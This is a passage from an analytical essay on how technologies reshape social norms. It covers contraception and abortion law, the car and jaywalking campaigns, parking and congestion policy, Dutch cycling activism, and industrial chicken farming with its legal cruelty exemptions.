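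Goldin and Katz found that pill use among unmarried women aged 17 to 19 was 36 to 40 percent higher in states with lenient laws. Among college graduates, access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 41 percent. They estimate that access explains between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the fall in early marriage from women born in the 1940s to those born in the early 1950s.

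They suggest that the pill made long professional training less risky for women. A woman who wanted to become a doctor no longer had to choose between years of abstinence and the risk that a pregnancy would interrupt her studies. As more people put off marriage, someone who waited also had more unmarried partners to choose from, which made waiting more attractive to others, including women who did not take the pill. These increasing returns to adoption could have made a small initial change much larger. However, men also began to place more value on a wife's career, so women with poorer job prospects became less sought after.

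Women made up 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Goldin and Katz estimate that access to the pill accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of the 1.7-point rise in the share of college-educated women who worked as doctors or lawyers between 1970 and 1990. This part of their evidence is weaker, because it compares women born in different years rather than women in different states. The later-born women also grew up with a revived feminist movement and new laws against sex discrimination.

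Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, extended the comparison between states to women at all levels of education. Legal access to the pill before age 21 made a first birth before 22 about 14 to 18 percent less likely. Among women aged 26 to 30, early access raised the share in the labour force by about 8 percent and annual working time by at least 68 hours. Bailey also checked whether states that changed their laws early were already different in 1960. Of the many characteristics tested, including women's wages and employment, only the size of the Catholic population predicted when a state changed its law. This makes it more plausible that the laws caused the differences.

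### The effect of legal abortion

Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, found two problems with this research. One was that four earlier studies disagreed about when young unmarried women could first legally get the pill without their parents' consent in 35 of 51 places (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). Myers searched statutes, court rulings and newspapers anew, and arrived at dates that differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 places and from Bailey's in 20.

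The more serious problem was that access to abortion changed in the same years. Five states repealed their bans in 1970, and the Supreme Court made abortion legal nationwide in 1973. Laws that let young women consent to contraception often came at the same time as laws that let them consent to abortion. Goldin and Katz's study and Bailey's both controlled for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether a young unmarried woman could have one without telling her parents.

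When Myers included both kinds of access, the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who married before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or 5.5 points where minors could consent to it themselves. It reduced the share who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 and 5.0 points, respectively. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), reaches the same conclusion and adds that the pill probably did fuel the sexual revolution. According to a passage quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2017), ready access to abortion reduced first births before 19 by 34 percent, first marriages by 19 percent, and marriages that followed a pregnancy by 63 percent.

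The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues shows how the pill could change sexual behaviour without reducing births. More young women had sex before marriage, which offset the lower risk of pregnancy for each of them. In 1900, 26 percent did so at a 45 percent risk of pregnancy, so about 12 percent of all young women became pregnant. In 2000, 64 percent did so at a 20 percent risk, so about 13 percent became pregnant.

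Myers's findings are compatible with the general argument about shame, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count abortion as a way of avoiding a birth. But the findings imply that judges and legislators played a larger role in the change than accounts of the pill as revolutionary suggest.

The claims about careers are now weaker, though not refuted. Myers's 2012 paper tested the age of marriage and motherhood, not jobs or hours of work. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR) review *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* points out that a young woman who expects to control when she has children may study longer or choose a more demanding career, even if she would not have become pregnant anyway. That could explain some of Goldin and Katz's results. It supports Bailey's argument less, because Bailey claimed that the pill increased women's work by delaying first births,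 the effect that Myers disputes. Abortion access seems to have affected employment. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Abortion Access* reports that it raised labour-force participation by 2 percentage points among all women and by 6.9 points among Black women.

### A simulated society whose values change

*Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) presents a second formal account, a computer simulation that starts from moral problems instead of parents' choices. De Wildt and van de Poel treat values as tools that help a society notice and deal with these problems.

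The simulated agents have needs, such as energy, and meet them with technologies. They prefer technologies that are acceptable under their society's values and that they have often used before. Each use can make a moral problem worse. Agents notice the problem fairly early if their society has a value that bears on it, and otherwise only when it becomes severe. A society without environmental values, for instance, may burn coal until the damage is severe, and only then start to value sustainability.

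Agents who notice a problem can give the relevant value more importance, either temporarily or permanently, or try to invent a technology that fits the society's values. A value fades if the problem it deals with has not occurred for some time. De Wildt and van de Poel ran the simulation 7,168 times, varying settings such as how quickly values fade, how open the society is to change, and how suddenly its needs shift.

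| Result | What happens | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values | The society keeps its values and uses them to notice problems early | Values fade slowly (a memory setting above about 20 out of 100) |
| Moral revolution | The importance of values changes sharply in a short time | Many moral problems, large shifts in needs, and few existing values, often only two |
| Many short lock-ins | Agents repeatedly return to a technology that their society finds unacceptable | Mostly temporary changes in values, and little innovation |
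| Several larger lock-ins | Agents go on using such a technology for longer | Mostly permanent changes in values, even with a lot of innovation |

The two kinds of lock-in have different causes. After a temporary change in values, agents go back to their old view and the old problem returns. After a permanent change, a familiar technology may become unacceptable long before anyone invents a replacement. De Wildt and van de Poel had expected lock-in to require both changing values and little innovation, but the results did not confirm this.

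De Wildt and van de Poel use "lock-in" more narrowly than usual, to cover only technologies that people consider wrong. Their simulation also cannot produce the kind of lock-in that David claimed for QWERTY, because agents always switch to an acceptable technology if one exists. The result on stable values is partly built in, since they choose how quickly values fade. The simulation adds the finding that societies with short memories end up with more severe moral problems. They did not compare any of the results with historical data, so the model shows only that these patterns could arise from a few simple rules.

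They give the sexual revolution as an example of a moral revolution, but it does not fit their model well. In the simulation, a technology usually creates a problem and a value becomes more important in response. Contraception instead made an old problem less likely each time people had sex. The closest match in the simulation is a value that fades after its problem stops occurring, but births outside marriage became more common as the stigma declined. The agents also share one set of values, so the simulation leaves out disagreements between parents and children, which were central to this case. The model of shame has faults, but it explains this change better.

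### How much of the change did anyone plan?

This case is much less accidental than the domestication of crops, because some of the people involved deliberately campaigned for the change. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which treated contraceptives as obscene and banned them from the mail. The campaigner Margaret Sanger opened the first American birth control clinic in 1916, in defiance of state law. In 1950 she persuaded the heiress Katharine Dexter McCormick to pay for research on a contraceptive pill. The Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives for married couples in 1965, and in 1972 it overturned a Massachusetts ban on selling them to unmarried people.

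Other important steps had little to do with sex. Most states lowered the age of majority because the government was drafting 18-year-olds, who were too young to vote, to fight in Vietnam. The same change let unmarried women of 18 get the pill without asking their parents. Couples who used contraception wanted to avoid a pregnancy, and parents who said less about chastity may have had other worries. Campaigners and judges deliberately widened access to contraception, but no one could decide that most young women would have sex before marriage or that far fewer people would condemn them for it.

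The new norm does not appear to be locked in, at least if the model of shame is right. Friends' influence adds only about 3 percentage points to the simulated share of women who have sex before marriage, so the new behaviour does little to sustain itself. If pregnancy became much harder to avoid, parents would have reason to teach shame again. However, people who have come to believe that sex before marriage is harmless might not readily return to the old rule.

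Many people regard the change as moral progress. The old rule did the most harm to women and to children who had done nothing wrong. Under English common law, a child of unmarried parents was *filius nullius*, "child of nobody", and had no claim on either parent for support. From the late 1960s, the United States and many Western European countries removed most of the legal disadvantages these children faced, and in 2005 France dropped the concept of illegitimacy from its civil code.

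Others still think that sex belongs only in marriage, and an economic explanation of the old norm cannot prove them wrong. If the norm existed only to protect women and children from poverty, contraception removed much of the reason for it. But sex before marriage may be wrong for some other reason, in which case contraception only made it easier to do wrong without being found out.

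## The car and the use of streets

People bought cars and used contraception for their own reasons, but both technologies changed what society considered acceptable. In American cities around 1910, most people thought of the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, vendors sold goods from pushcarts and children played in the roadway. By 1930 most people agreed, some of them grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles. Norton (2007) traces this change through the history of the word "jaywalker" in *Street Rivals* and shows that motoring organisations campaigned for the change, which makes the early history of the car a doubtful example of unplanned change.

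### From public space to motor road

At first the law mostly favoured people on foot. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city and not to "the automobilists", and juries usually gave pedestrians the benefit of the doubt. Most people held anyone who drove faster than horse-drawn traffic solely responsible for any harm that followed. But speed was a large part of a car's appeal, so motorists who used their cars as intended broke the customs of the street.

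Probably more than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Safety parades portrayed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Norton argues that the scare convinced manufacturers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought a street was for.

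One of their methods was ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The word first applied to people who got in the way of other pedestrians. When New York's police commissioner used it in 1915 for anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name". Safety campaigns then made the word familiar. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and San Francisco held mock trials in the street. At a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown who was playing a jaywalker.

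Car makers also tried to influence how newspapers explained accidents. Their trade association, which included every major manufacturer except Ford, gave reporters blank forms and used the completed ones to compile statistics on who was to blame. George Graham, the manufacturer who proposed this service, announced before any forms came back that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. In five large newspapers, Norton found 119 articles that used "jaywalker" or a related word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

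Laws against jaywalking had little effect until publicity prepared the public for them. In Kansas City, women whom the police tried to keep out of the roadway hit the officers with their parasols. Los Angeles had more success. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, who drafted a code that took effect in January 1925. The code required downtown pedestrians to stay within crosswalks and obey signals. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about the rules. The police at first blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. Within a year a reporter found that pedestrians obeyed the signals, and other cities copied the code.

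These campaigns changed a norm, shifting disapproval from drivers who sped through a crowd to pedestrians who stepped into the road. It is less clear that anyone's values changed, because both sides appealed to the safety of children. Parents and judges had wanted slower cars, while the Los Angeles automobile club wanted children off the road and surveyed sites for forty pedestrian tunnels near schools.

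### How much did the campaign matter?

Norton presents strong evidence that motoring groups wanted this result and worked for it, but there is less evidence that they caused it. Pedestrians were already giving way because a car could kill them, and parents had begun to teach their children to look both ways. Norton notes that even after the new laws, most people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. Britain's streets also became motor roads, although Britain never adopted a general law against jaywalking.

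Historians also disagree about what the public wanted. Scott Bottles concluded that the people of Los Angeles chose to make room for the car, while Clay McShane emphasises an alliance between motoring groups and city planners. The Cincinnati vote fits both views. It followed a one-sided campaign, but advertising alone is unlikely to explain a margin of seven to one.

The campaigners probably made the change faster and more complete. They wanted a secure place for cars in existing streets. Some planners hoped to rebuild city centres around the car, but few of the people who handed out cards about jaywalking probably wanted suburbs where people had to drive to buy milk.

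### How one step led to the next

Many of the later steps had modest local purposes. Councils widened roads to relieve traffic jams. Zoning, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1926, kept factory smoke away from homes, but it often kept shops away as well. After the Second World War, most American cities came to require new buildings to have a minimum number of parking spaces, so that visitors' cars would not fill nearby streets. The planning scholar Donald Shoup argued in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005) that officials often based these minimums on the busiest hours at suburban sites where parking was free. Officials who did this were assuming that almost everyone would drive and that nobody would pay to park.

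A hypothetical town shows how such steps can build on one another. Each day 1,000 people go shopping, 200 by car and 800 by tram. The tram costs $600 a day to run, and each passenger pays $1.

| Step | Reason for it | Drivers | Tram passengers | Tram's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 200 | 800 | $200 |
| The council widens the main road | Traffic jams | 300 | 700 | $100 |
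| The council requires new shops to provide parking | Parked cars fill nearby streets | 300 | 700 | $100 |
| A grocer opens at the edge of town | Land for parking is cheaper there | 450 | 550 | −$50 |
| The tram company closes the line | It is losing money | Up to 1,000 | 0 | – |

The parking rule changes where the grocer builds. A shop needs 1,000 square metres of land, which costs $200 a square metre in the centre and $50 at the edge. Without the rule, the grocer would build in the centre, because the site costs $150,000 more but the extra customers who come by tram are worth $200,000. The rule requires another 1,000 square metres for parking, enough for about 33 cars and the lanes between them. This raises the extra cost of the central site to $300,000, so the grocer builds at the edge.

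Suppose the council repeals the parking rule after the tram has gone. The central site again costs only $150,000 more than the one at the edge. But without the tram, the extra customers there are worth perhaps $50,000, so the next grocer also builds at the edge. The parking rules are the same as at the start but the grocer's decision is different, which makes the outcome path dependent. If zoning also forbids shops among the houses, residents cannot walk to a closer one instead.

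The closure of tram lines sometimes involved corporate wrongdoing. In 1949 an American jury convicted General Motors and several other companies of conspiring to monopolise the supply of buses and fuel to transit firms in which they had invested. But many tram companies were losing passengers before those investments, and British cities closed almost all their tram lines without any such conspiracy.

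### Carbon lock-in

In the invented town, a shop, a tram company and a council respond to one another. The management scholar Gregory Unruh described the same process in whole economies in "Understanding Carbon Lock-in" (2000). He used the term "techno-institutional complex" for the technologies and institutions that support one another and keep industrial countries dependent on fossil fuels.

Cheaper cars brought more drivers, who wanted better roads and more filling stations, and these made a car more useful to the next buyer. Railway gauge shows the same increasing returns. Unruh adds that institutions also grow around a technology. Universities train road engineers, motorists form associations, and governments set up highway departments. From 1956 the United States put federal fuel taxes into a fund for building highways, so more driving paid for more roads, which encouraged more driving.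 Households then chose homes and jobs assuming they would have a car. The criminologist Ian Loader treats the car as one part of a system that includes roads, industries and filling stations.

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a large enough subsidy can always bring people back to the losing technology. Unruh's account helps explain why nobody may offer one. A government that might pay for trams also collects fuel tax, answers to voters who drive, and takes advice from engineers who have spent their careers on roads. The account explains why a system lasts better than it predicts when the system will end, because it includes no measure of how strongly the parts hold together.

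Carbon lock-in is different from dependence on cars. Electric cars don't burn petrol, but they need the same roads and parking spaces. A country could therefore stop burning petrol while most of its people still have to drive.

### Different standards for driving

People who grow up among cars may also come to judge them leniently. *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023) is named for the shared assumptions that lead people to excuse harm from driving when they would condemn similar harm from something else. In October 2016 the polling company YouGov put five statements to 2,157 adults in the United Kingdom. Of these, 1,053 chosen at random judged statements about driving, and the other 1,104 judged versions with one or two key words changed. For example, one group judged whether people should refrain from driving in crowded areas where others have to breathe the car fumes, while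 the other judged the same statement about smoking and cigarette fumes.

Goddard's *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity* (2024) repeated the experiment with 403 Americans. The table gives the three pairs with the largest gaps. Some of the British figures come from Swansea University's *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023) and Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023).

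| View | UK, driving | UK, other version | US, driving | US, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should not drive (or smoke) where many others must breathe the fumes | 17% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| Anyone who drives (or works) must accept the risk of serious injury | 61% | 31% | 75% | 34% |
| The police should act if a thief takes a car (or belongings) left in the street | 87% | 37% | 95% | 53% |

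In the fourth pair, 28 percent of respondents in the United States agreed that society must simply accept the consequences of driving, and 15 percent said the same of drinking alcohol. In the fifth, very few people in either country approved of a delivery driver or a chef bending a few safety rules for the sake of the business, and the difference between the two jobs was too small to distinguish from chance.

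Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Britons who did not drive gave mostly similar answers. Only 31 percent of them objected to driving in crowded areas, compared with 18 percent of drivers.

The larger gaps are hard to interpret because the paired situations differ in relevant ways. Walker and colleagues say that each pair expresses one principle, so a rational person would answer both versions alike. But cars carry food and take people to work, while cigarettes do little for anyone except the smoker. Someone could weigh the fumes equally in both cases and still object only to smoking, because people would lose much more from a ban on driving. The question about theft has a similar flaw, since streets have places for parking cars, whereas a bag on the pavement looks lost or abandoned. The delivery driver and the chef are the most closely matched pair, since both break safety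 rules for profit, and that pair produced no clear gap.

Ian Walker replied, according to Streetsblog USA, that many car journeys are unnecessary and that better planning would let people reach a grocery without a car. This is a reasonable criticism of how towns are built, but it also implies that people who need a car for groceries have a practical reason to excuse driving, so their answers need not show a double standard. Walker and colleagues acknowledge picking questions likely to reveal a difference. A fairer test might compare car fumes with smoke from a stove that heats a home, because both come from something useful.

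The results of the comparison with smoking also depend on when people are asked. In Streetsblog SF's *Car Dependency Is a Public Health Threat* (2024), Goddard said that the American result partly reflects decades of campaigns against smoking. In 1950, when people smoked in offices and trains, the gap would probably have been much smaller, even if attitudes to cars had been the same as they are now.

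Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) later surveyed 2,035 people in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States for *Why do cars get a free ride?*, and this time everyone judged both versions of each statement. On a seven-point scale, people agreed more strongly with the statement about cigarette fumes than with the one about car fumes, by 1.8 points in the Netherlands, 2.3 in Britain and 2.4 in the United States. On a combined score from five pairs of statements, the Dutch showed clearly less bias in favour of cars than the British and Americans, who did not differ significantly from each other.

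However, the combined score may not measure a single attitude. Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related, with a consistency of 0.28, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Two of the pairs showed a bias against cars. People were less willing to accept traffic deaths as unpreventable than deaths from disease, and less willing to subsidise drivers than cyclists. The samples came from an online panel and did not represent the three populations. These studies show convincingly that people excuse car fumes more readily than cigarette smoke, but the evidence for a general bias towards cars is weaker.

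Walker and te Brömmelstroet also found that 66 percent of the Americans thought they cared more about travel without cars than their neighbours did, and only 8 percent thought they cared less. If the respondents were typical, many people must have underestimated how much others agreed with them. A norm in favour of cars could then persist even after some people had privately stopped supporting it. But people who answer online surveys may really differ from their neighbours.

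### The Dutch change of course

The Netherlands adopted the car late but quickly. It had 45 cars per 1,000 people in 1960 and about 200 by 1970. Cities tore down houses to widen roads and turned squares into car parks. Road deaths rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to 3,264 in 1972, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV (*How has the number of road deaths developed since 1950?*) and DutchNews.nl (2023). By 1970, more than 400 children under 14 were dying on the roads each year.

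99% Invisible's *De Fiets is Niets* recounts how a driver killed six-year-old Simone Langenhoff in October 1971 as she cycled to school. Her father, the journalist Vic Langenhoff, published an article called "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"), and a protest group took the title as its name. *Mobility protests in the Netherlands of the 1970s* (Bruno, Dekker and Lindenberg Lemos, 2021) describes how activists occupied the sites of fatal accidents and closed streets so that children could play. The 1973 oil crisis helped them, because the government banned driving on some Sundays to save fuel and people saw what their cities were like without traffic.

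Local groups formed a national Cyclists' Union in 1975. Its members mapped the places where cycling was dangerous or unpleasant, which gave engineers information they had never collected. Cities restricted traffic in their centres and built *woonerven*, residential streets where cars must move slowly among people on foot. In 1977 Groningen divided its centre into four sectors and stopped cars from driving directly between them, which made short trips across town quicker by bicycle.

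*Between Protest and Counter-Expertise* (Dekker 2022) gives several reasons why this was possible. When cycling was at its lowest, around 1970, people in many Dutch cities still made about 30 percent of their trips by bicycle. The country also had many cycle paths outside its cities, partly because the government had taxed bicycles from 1926 to 1941 and engineers felt obliged to build paths in return. Dutch officials were used to negotiating with organised groups, and the danger of traffic to children worried people of every political party.

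The number of cyclists was probably the most important of these conditions. Americans in the 1920s had also mourned children and demanded slower cars, so outrage was not enough by itself. But in the Netherlands, millions of people still owned a bicycle and lived close enough to work or school to use it. Bruno and colleagues therefore doubt that other countries can get the same result just by building cycle lanes. Similarly, early farmers could return to wild food only while there was enough of it to feed them. Bruno and colleagues rely partly on interviews with ten activists and officials, who may remember their own part as larger than it was, but cycling figures support the main point.

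The fall in road deaths is weaker evidence of a change of course. Deaths began to fall in 1973, before most of the new street designs existed, and seat belts and safer cars also saved lives. SWOV counts only 20 deaths among children under 15 in 2023. But *More road traffic deaths in 2025*, from the national statistics office CBS, shows that deaths among people in cars fell from 543 in 2000 to 228 in 2025, while deaths among cyclists rose from 233 to 281. Total deaths reached 759 in 2025, the most since 2007. The rise in cyclist deaths in 2025 was entirely among men aged 70 and over, and older cyclists' risk of dying, adjusted for age, has not increased since 2000.

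Cycling is better evidence, though it shows only that the protests stopped its decline and preserved it as an alternative to the car. In 2022 the Dutch made over 28 percent of their trips by bicycle, according to official figures reported by Pitane Blue. For journeys of up to 7.5 kilometres, cars and bicycles have about equal shares, according to *Cycling facts 2023* (2024) from KiM, the government's transport research institute. Yet the country now has more cars per person than Britain, and road traffic grew again in 2024, as New Mobility's *KiM mobility study* (2025) notes. Bruno and colleagues find that later governments have promoted cycling without hindering drivers.

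### Removing parking rules and charging drivers

Several cities have recently undone some of the small steps that favoured cars. Seattle reduced or ended parking minimums near frequent public transport in 2012. C. J. Gabbe, Gregory Pierce and Gordon Clowers (2020) studied 868 residential developments from the following years and found that builders provided 40 percent less parking than the old rules would have required. That came to about 18,000 fewer spaces and saved an estimated $537 million. The old rules had evidently forced builders to provide more parking than they thought their tenants would pay for.

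Buffalo, New York, ended its minimum parking requirements citywide in 2017. Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler (2021) found that developments combining homes with shops or offices provided 53 percent fewer spaces than the old rules had required. Single-use developments, taken together, provided more than the old minimum. Their builders may have followed habit, or expected nearly everyone to arrive by car, as the second grocer did in the invented town. Removing a parking rule therefore has the most effect where people can already get around without a car. Neither study shows that residents drove less.

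Charging drivers has a more direct effect on traffic. In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial charge for driving into or out of the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. New York introduced a charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, and about 11 percent fewer vehicles entered during the first year. Both cities already had extensive public transport, so many drivers could easily switch to it.

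Public opinion in Stockholm also changed. Only about a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial. In a referendum that September, after the trial had ended, a narrow majority voted to keep it, and within five years support had reached about 70 percent. The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson, who helped design the scheme, found that many supporters did not remember having opposed it. They may have changed their minds about what drivers owe to others, or they may just have liked the quieter streets and got used to paying.

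## The industrial chicken and the treatment of farm animals

Unlike the changes cars made to streets, the change in how farmers raise chickens happened mostly out of sight. People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. The great majority were chickens. The total rose by 1.85 percent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Our World in Data (2025) reports that about nine chickens are killed per person each year, four times the rate in the early 1960s. It also reports that around 99 percent of American livestock live on factory farms, which keep large numbers of animals in close confinement.

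### From the farmyard to the shed

A century ago most American farmers kept hens for their eggs, and chicken meat was a luxury. In 1923 Cecile Steele, a farmer's wife in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks, but the hatchery sent 500 by mistake. She raised them for meat, made a good profit and ordered 1,000 the next year.

Farmers could not yet keep such flocks indoors for long, because chickens without sunlight developed weak legs. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found in the early 1920s that vitamin D prevented this, according to *Making Meat* (Boyd, 2001), a history of the American industry. Farmers added cod-liver oil to the feed and could then keep birds inside all year. Electric heaters and feeders later saved labour. Raising 1,000 birds took about 250 hours of work in 1940 and 48 in 1955.

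Crowding helped diseases spread. One of them, pullorum, killed up to half the flock around Steele's farm. From 1935, a federal programme helped hatcheries find and remove infected breeding birds. In the late 1940s, scientists at the drug maker American Cyanamid found that chicks gained at least 10 percent more weight if their feed contained antibiotics. US regulators approved two antibiotics as feed additives in 1951, and by the 1970s all commercial poultry in the country received antibacterial drugs in their feed.

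The supermarket chain A&P sponsored "Chicken of Tomorrow" contests, with national winners in 1948 and 1951, to encourage farmers to breed meatier birds. A 1947 magazine article, quoted by National Geographic, described the goal as "one bird chunky enough for the whole family". Charles Vantress of California won both contests with a crossbreed. By the early 1950s, more than two-thirds of American broilers (chickens raised for meat) descended from prizewinners.

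Boyd's figures show the combined effect. In 1935 a broiler took 112 days to reach a market weight of 2.8 pounds and ate 4.4 pounds of feed per pound of body weight. In 1995 it reached 4.7 pounds in 47 days and ate 1.9 pounds of feed per pound. Chicken became cheaper, and Americans ate about four times as much of it per person in 2005 as in 1950.

Breeders wanted faster growth, and A&P wanted a product that would sell, but none of the people behind these steps had to decide whether billions of birds should spend their lives in sheds.

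### Three strains on the same feed

Better feed and housing might explain much of this growth. To isolate the effect of breeding, the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised 180 chicks from each of three strains under the same conditions, in a study published in 2014. Two strains came from flocks that had not been bred for growth since 1957 and 1978, respectively. The third was a commercial broiler from 2005.

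| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Daily weight gain in the sixth week | 21 g | 43 g | 100 g |
| Feed per gram of weight gained, first 42 days | 2.9 g | 1.9 g | 1.7 g |
| Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

At eight weeks the 2005 bird weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 bird. Since all three strains ate the same diet, the difference must be mostly genetic. The experiment probably makes the older birds look somewhat worse than they were, because the diet followed recommendations for the 2005 strain and the 1957 birds spilled a lot of their feed.

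Zuidhof and colleagues measured growth and anatomy but did not measure suffering, though they noticed that the 2005 birds stood with their legs further apart and held themselves less upright. Earlier research had linked selection for growth to skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and changes in immunity. Boyd cites an experiment in which birds of a 1991 strain died up to three times as often as birds of a 1957 strain. Large muscles need more oxygen, and in susceptible birds the blood vessels of the lungs cannot carry enough blood, which overloads the heart. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably has this effect.

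The parents of broilers inherit the same appetite but must live long enough to breed, and they become too heavy to stay healthy if they eat as much as they want. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, which leaves the birds hungry for much of their lives.

### The cost of going back

A farmer who dislikes fast-growing birds usually cannot choose a different breed. In the American system, a few large companies own the birds and the feed mills and pay farmers to raise the chicks, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Business of Broilers* also describes. By Boyd's account, the farmer supplies the labour and the buildings. Around 2000, four chicken houses cost roughly $500,000, while a contract typically covered a single flock for six or seven weeks. A farmer who had borrowed that much to build them could not easily refuse the company's next delivery of chicks.

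The companies in turn depend on a small number of breeders. Commercial broilers are hybrids whose offspring vary widely in size and growth, so hatcheries have to keep buying new parent birds. By the early 1980s two firms controlled more than 60 percent of American breeding stock.

Slower-growing chickens also cost more to raise. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) estimates that a bird that reaches 2.2 kilograms in 56 days instead of about 35 would need 27 percent more feed energy. If feed makes up two-thirds of the cost of raising a chicken, the extra feed would add about 18 percent to that cost. With two weeks of cleaning between flocks, a shed would also produce about five flocks a year instead of seven. A company that switched alone would have to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit.

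But forecasts of such costs can be too high. Boyd reports estimates that a ban on antibiotics in animal feed would reduce production by 8 to 20 percent. In 2017 the United States stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics just to speed growth, and chicken production continued to rise. Farmers could still use these drugs against disease, so the change was smaller than the forecasts assumed. Still, one of the steps that helped build the industry proved fairly easy to undo.

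### When a common method becomes a lawful one

American laws against cruelty originally protected farm animals too. In *Beyond the Law* (1996), the lawyer David Wolfson found that 28 states had exempted "accepted", "common", "customary" or "normal" farming practices from these laws. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms* (2022) lists 37 states with such exemptions, although the two counts may not use exactly the same criteria. In those states a farmer may generally castrate a piglet without anaesthetic, while someone who did the same to a dog could face prosecution.

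Pennsylvania's animal cruelty law exempts any "normal agricultural operation". The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Purdon's Pennsylvania Statutes and Consolidated Statutes* defines this to cover practices "that farmers adopt, use or engage in year after year". Suppose one farmer starts using a painful method that saves money. While the method is rare, a prosecutor might call it cruel. If most other farmers copy it, it becomes normal and therefore lawful. Each farmer who adopts the method makes it legally safer for the next, which is a form of increasing returns.

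The exemption covers only practices accepted throughout the industry, as Judge Bowes wrote in an appeal concerning a Pennsylvania dairy farm. In late 2018 an undercover worker for the group Animal Outlook recorded 327 incidents there, including workers burning the horns off calves without anaesthetic, using tools that were not hot enough. The district attorney declined to prosecute and a trial court agreed, but the appeals court partly reversed that court's decision. Bowes also acknowledged that the law lets farmers do things that would count as torture if anyone else did them, provided they are established practice.

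New Jersey had declared "routine husbandry practices" humane and defined them as techniques commonly taught by veterinary schools, agricultural colleges and farm advisers. A state court found this definition too broad and found too little evidence that cutting off cows' tails was humane.

No federal statute specifically governs how farmers treat food animals on the farm, and the federal rules on humane slaughter exclude poultry. The Animal Welfare Institute lists several bills in Congress that would have changed this, but none passed.

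Legislators wrote these exemptions deliberately, but they did not have to approve each new method. They let the industry's habits set the standard, so the standard changed whenever the habits did. It could also become stricter this way. If nearly all farmers gave up a method, the few who still used it would find it harder to call it normal.

### Surveys, votes and purchases

Many people say they object to the result. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social change, surveyed about 1,000 US adults. Of these, 49 percent supported a ban on factory farming and 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet in a 2023 Gallup poll, about 4 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan.

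The survey answers probably overstate support for a ban. People tend to agree with statements that sound kind, and it is easy to support a ban that nobody expects. Closing slaughterhouses would mean giving up nearly all meat, which almost half of the country cannot have wanted. When the research group Rethink Priorities later asked about slaughterhouses in a way that encouraged careful thought, support fell to about 16 percent.

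Many respondents also seem to misunderstand what they buy. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 75 percent said they usually bought products from animals treated humanely. If 99 percent of livestock live on factory farms, most of these people must be mistaken or have a very generous idea of humane treatment. Labels with pictures of green fields make the mistake easy. Someone who misunderstands farm conditions can buy cheap chicken and still believe that cruelty is wrong.

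Votes are better evidence than surveys because they have consequences. In 2008 about 63 percent of California's voters supported a measure against cramped cages, and in 2016 about 78 percent of voters in Massachusetts supported a similar one. Cage-free eggs had a much smaller share of the market in both years. Voting for such a law while buying cheaper eggs is not necessarily hypocritical. Suppose a household eats the eggs of two hens, and cage-free eggs would cost it $30 more a year. Buying them helps two hens, while a law that costs the household the same $30 helps millions. A person could reasonably think the law is worth $30 but the purchase is not. Ithaca's train passengers faced a similar problem, since they could choose how to make each trip but not whether the railway survived.

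Some voters may not have expected to pay more. But when the economist Jayson Lusk studied supermarket sales around San Francisco during the 2008 campaign, he found that demand for cage-free eggs rose as newspapers covered the measure.

Practice may also change values. In a 2010 experiment, the psychologist Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some people dried beef and others nuts. Those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals. The effect of one snack is weak evidence about a lifetime of eating meat, but it suggests that people adjust their views to fit what they do.

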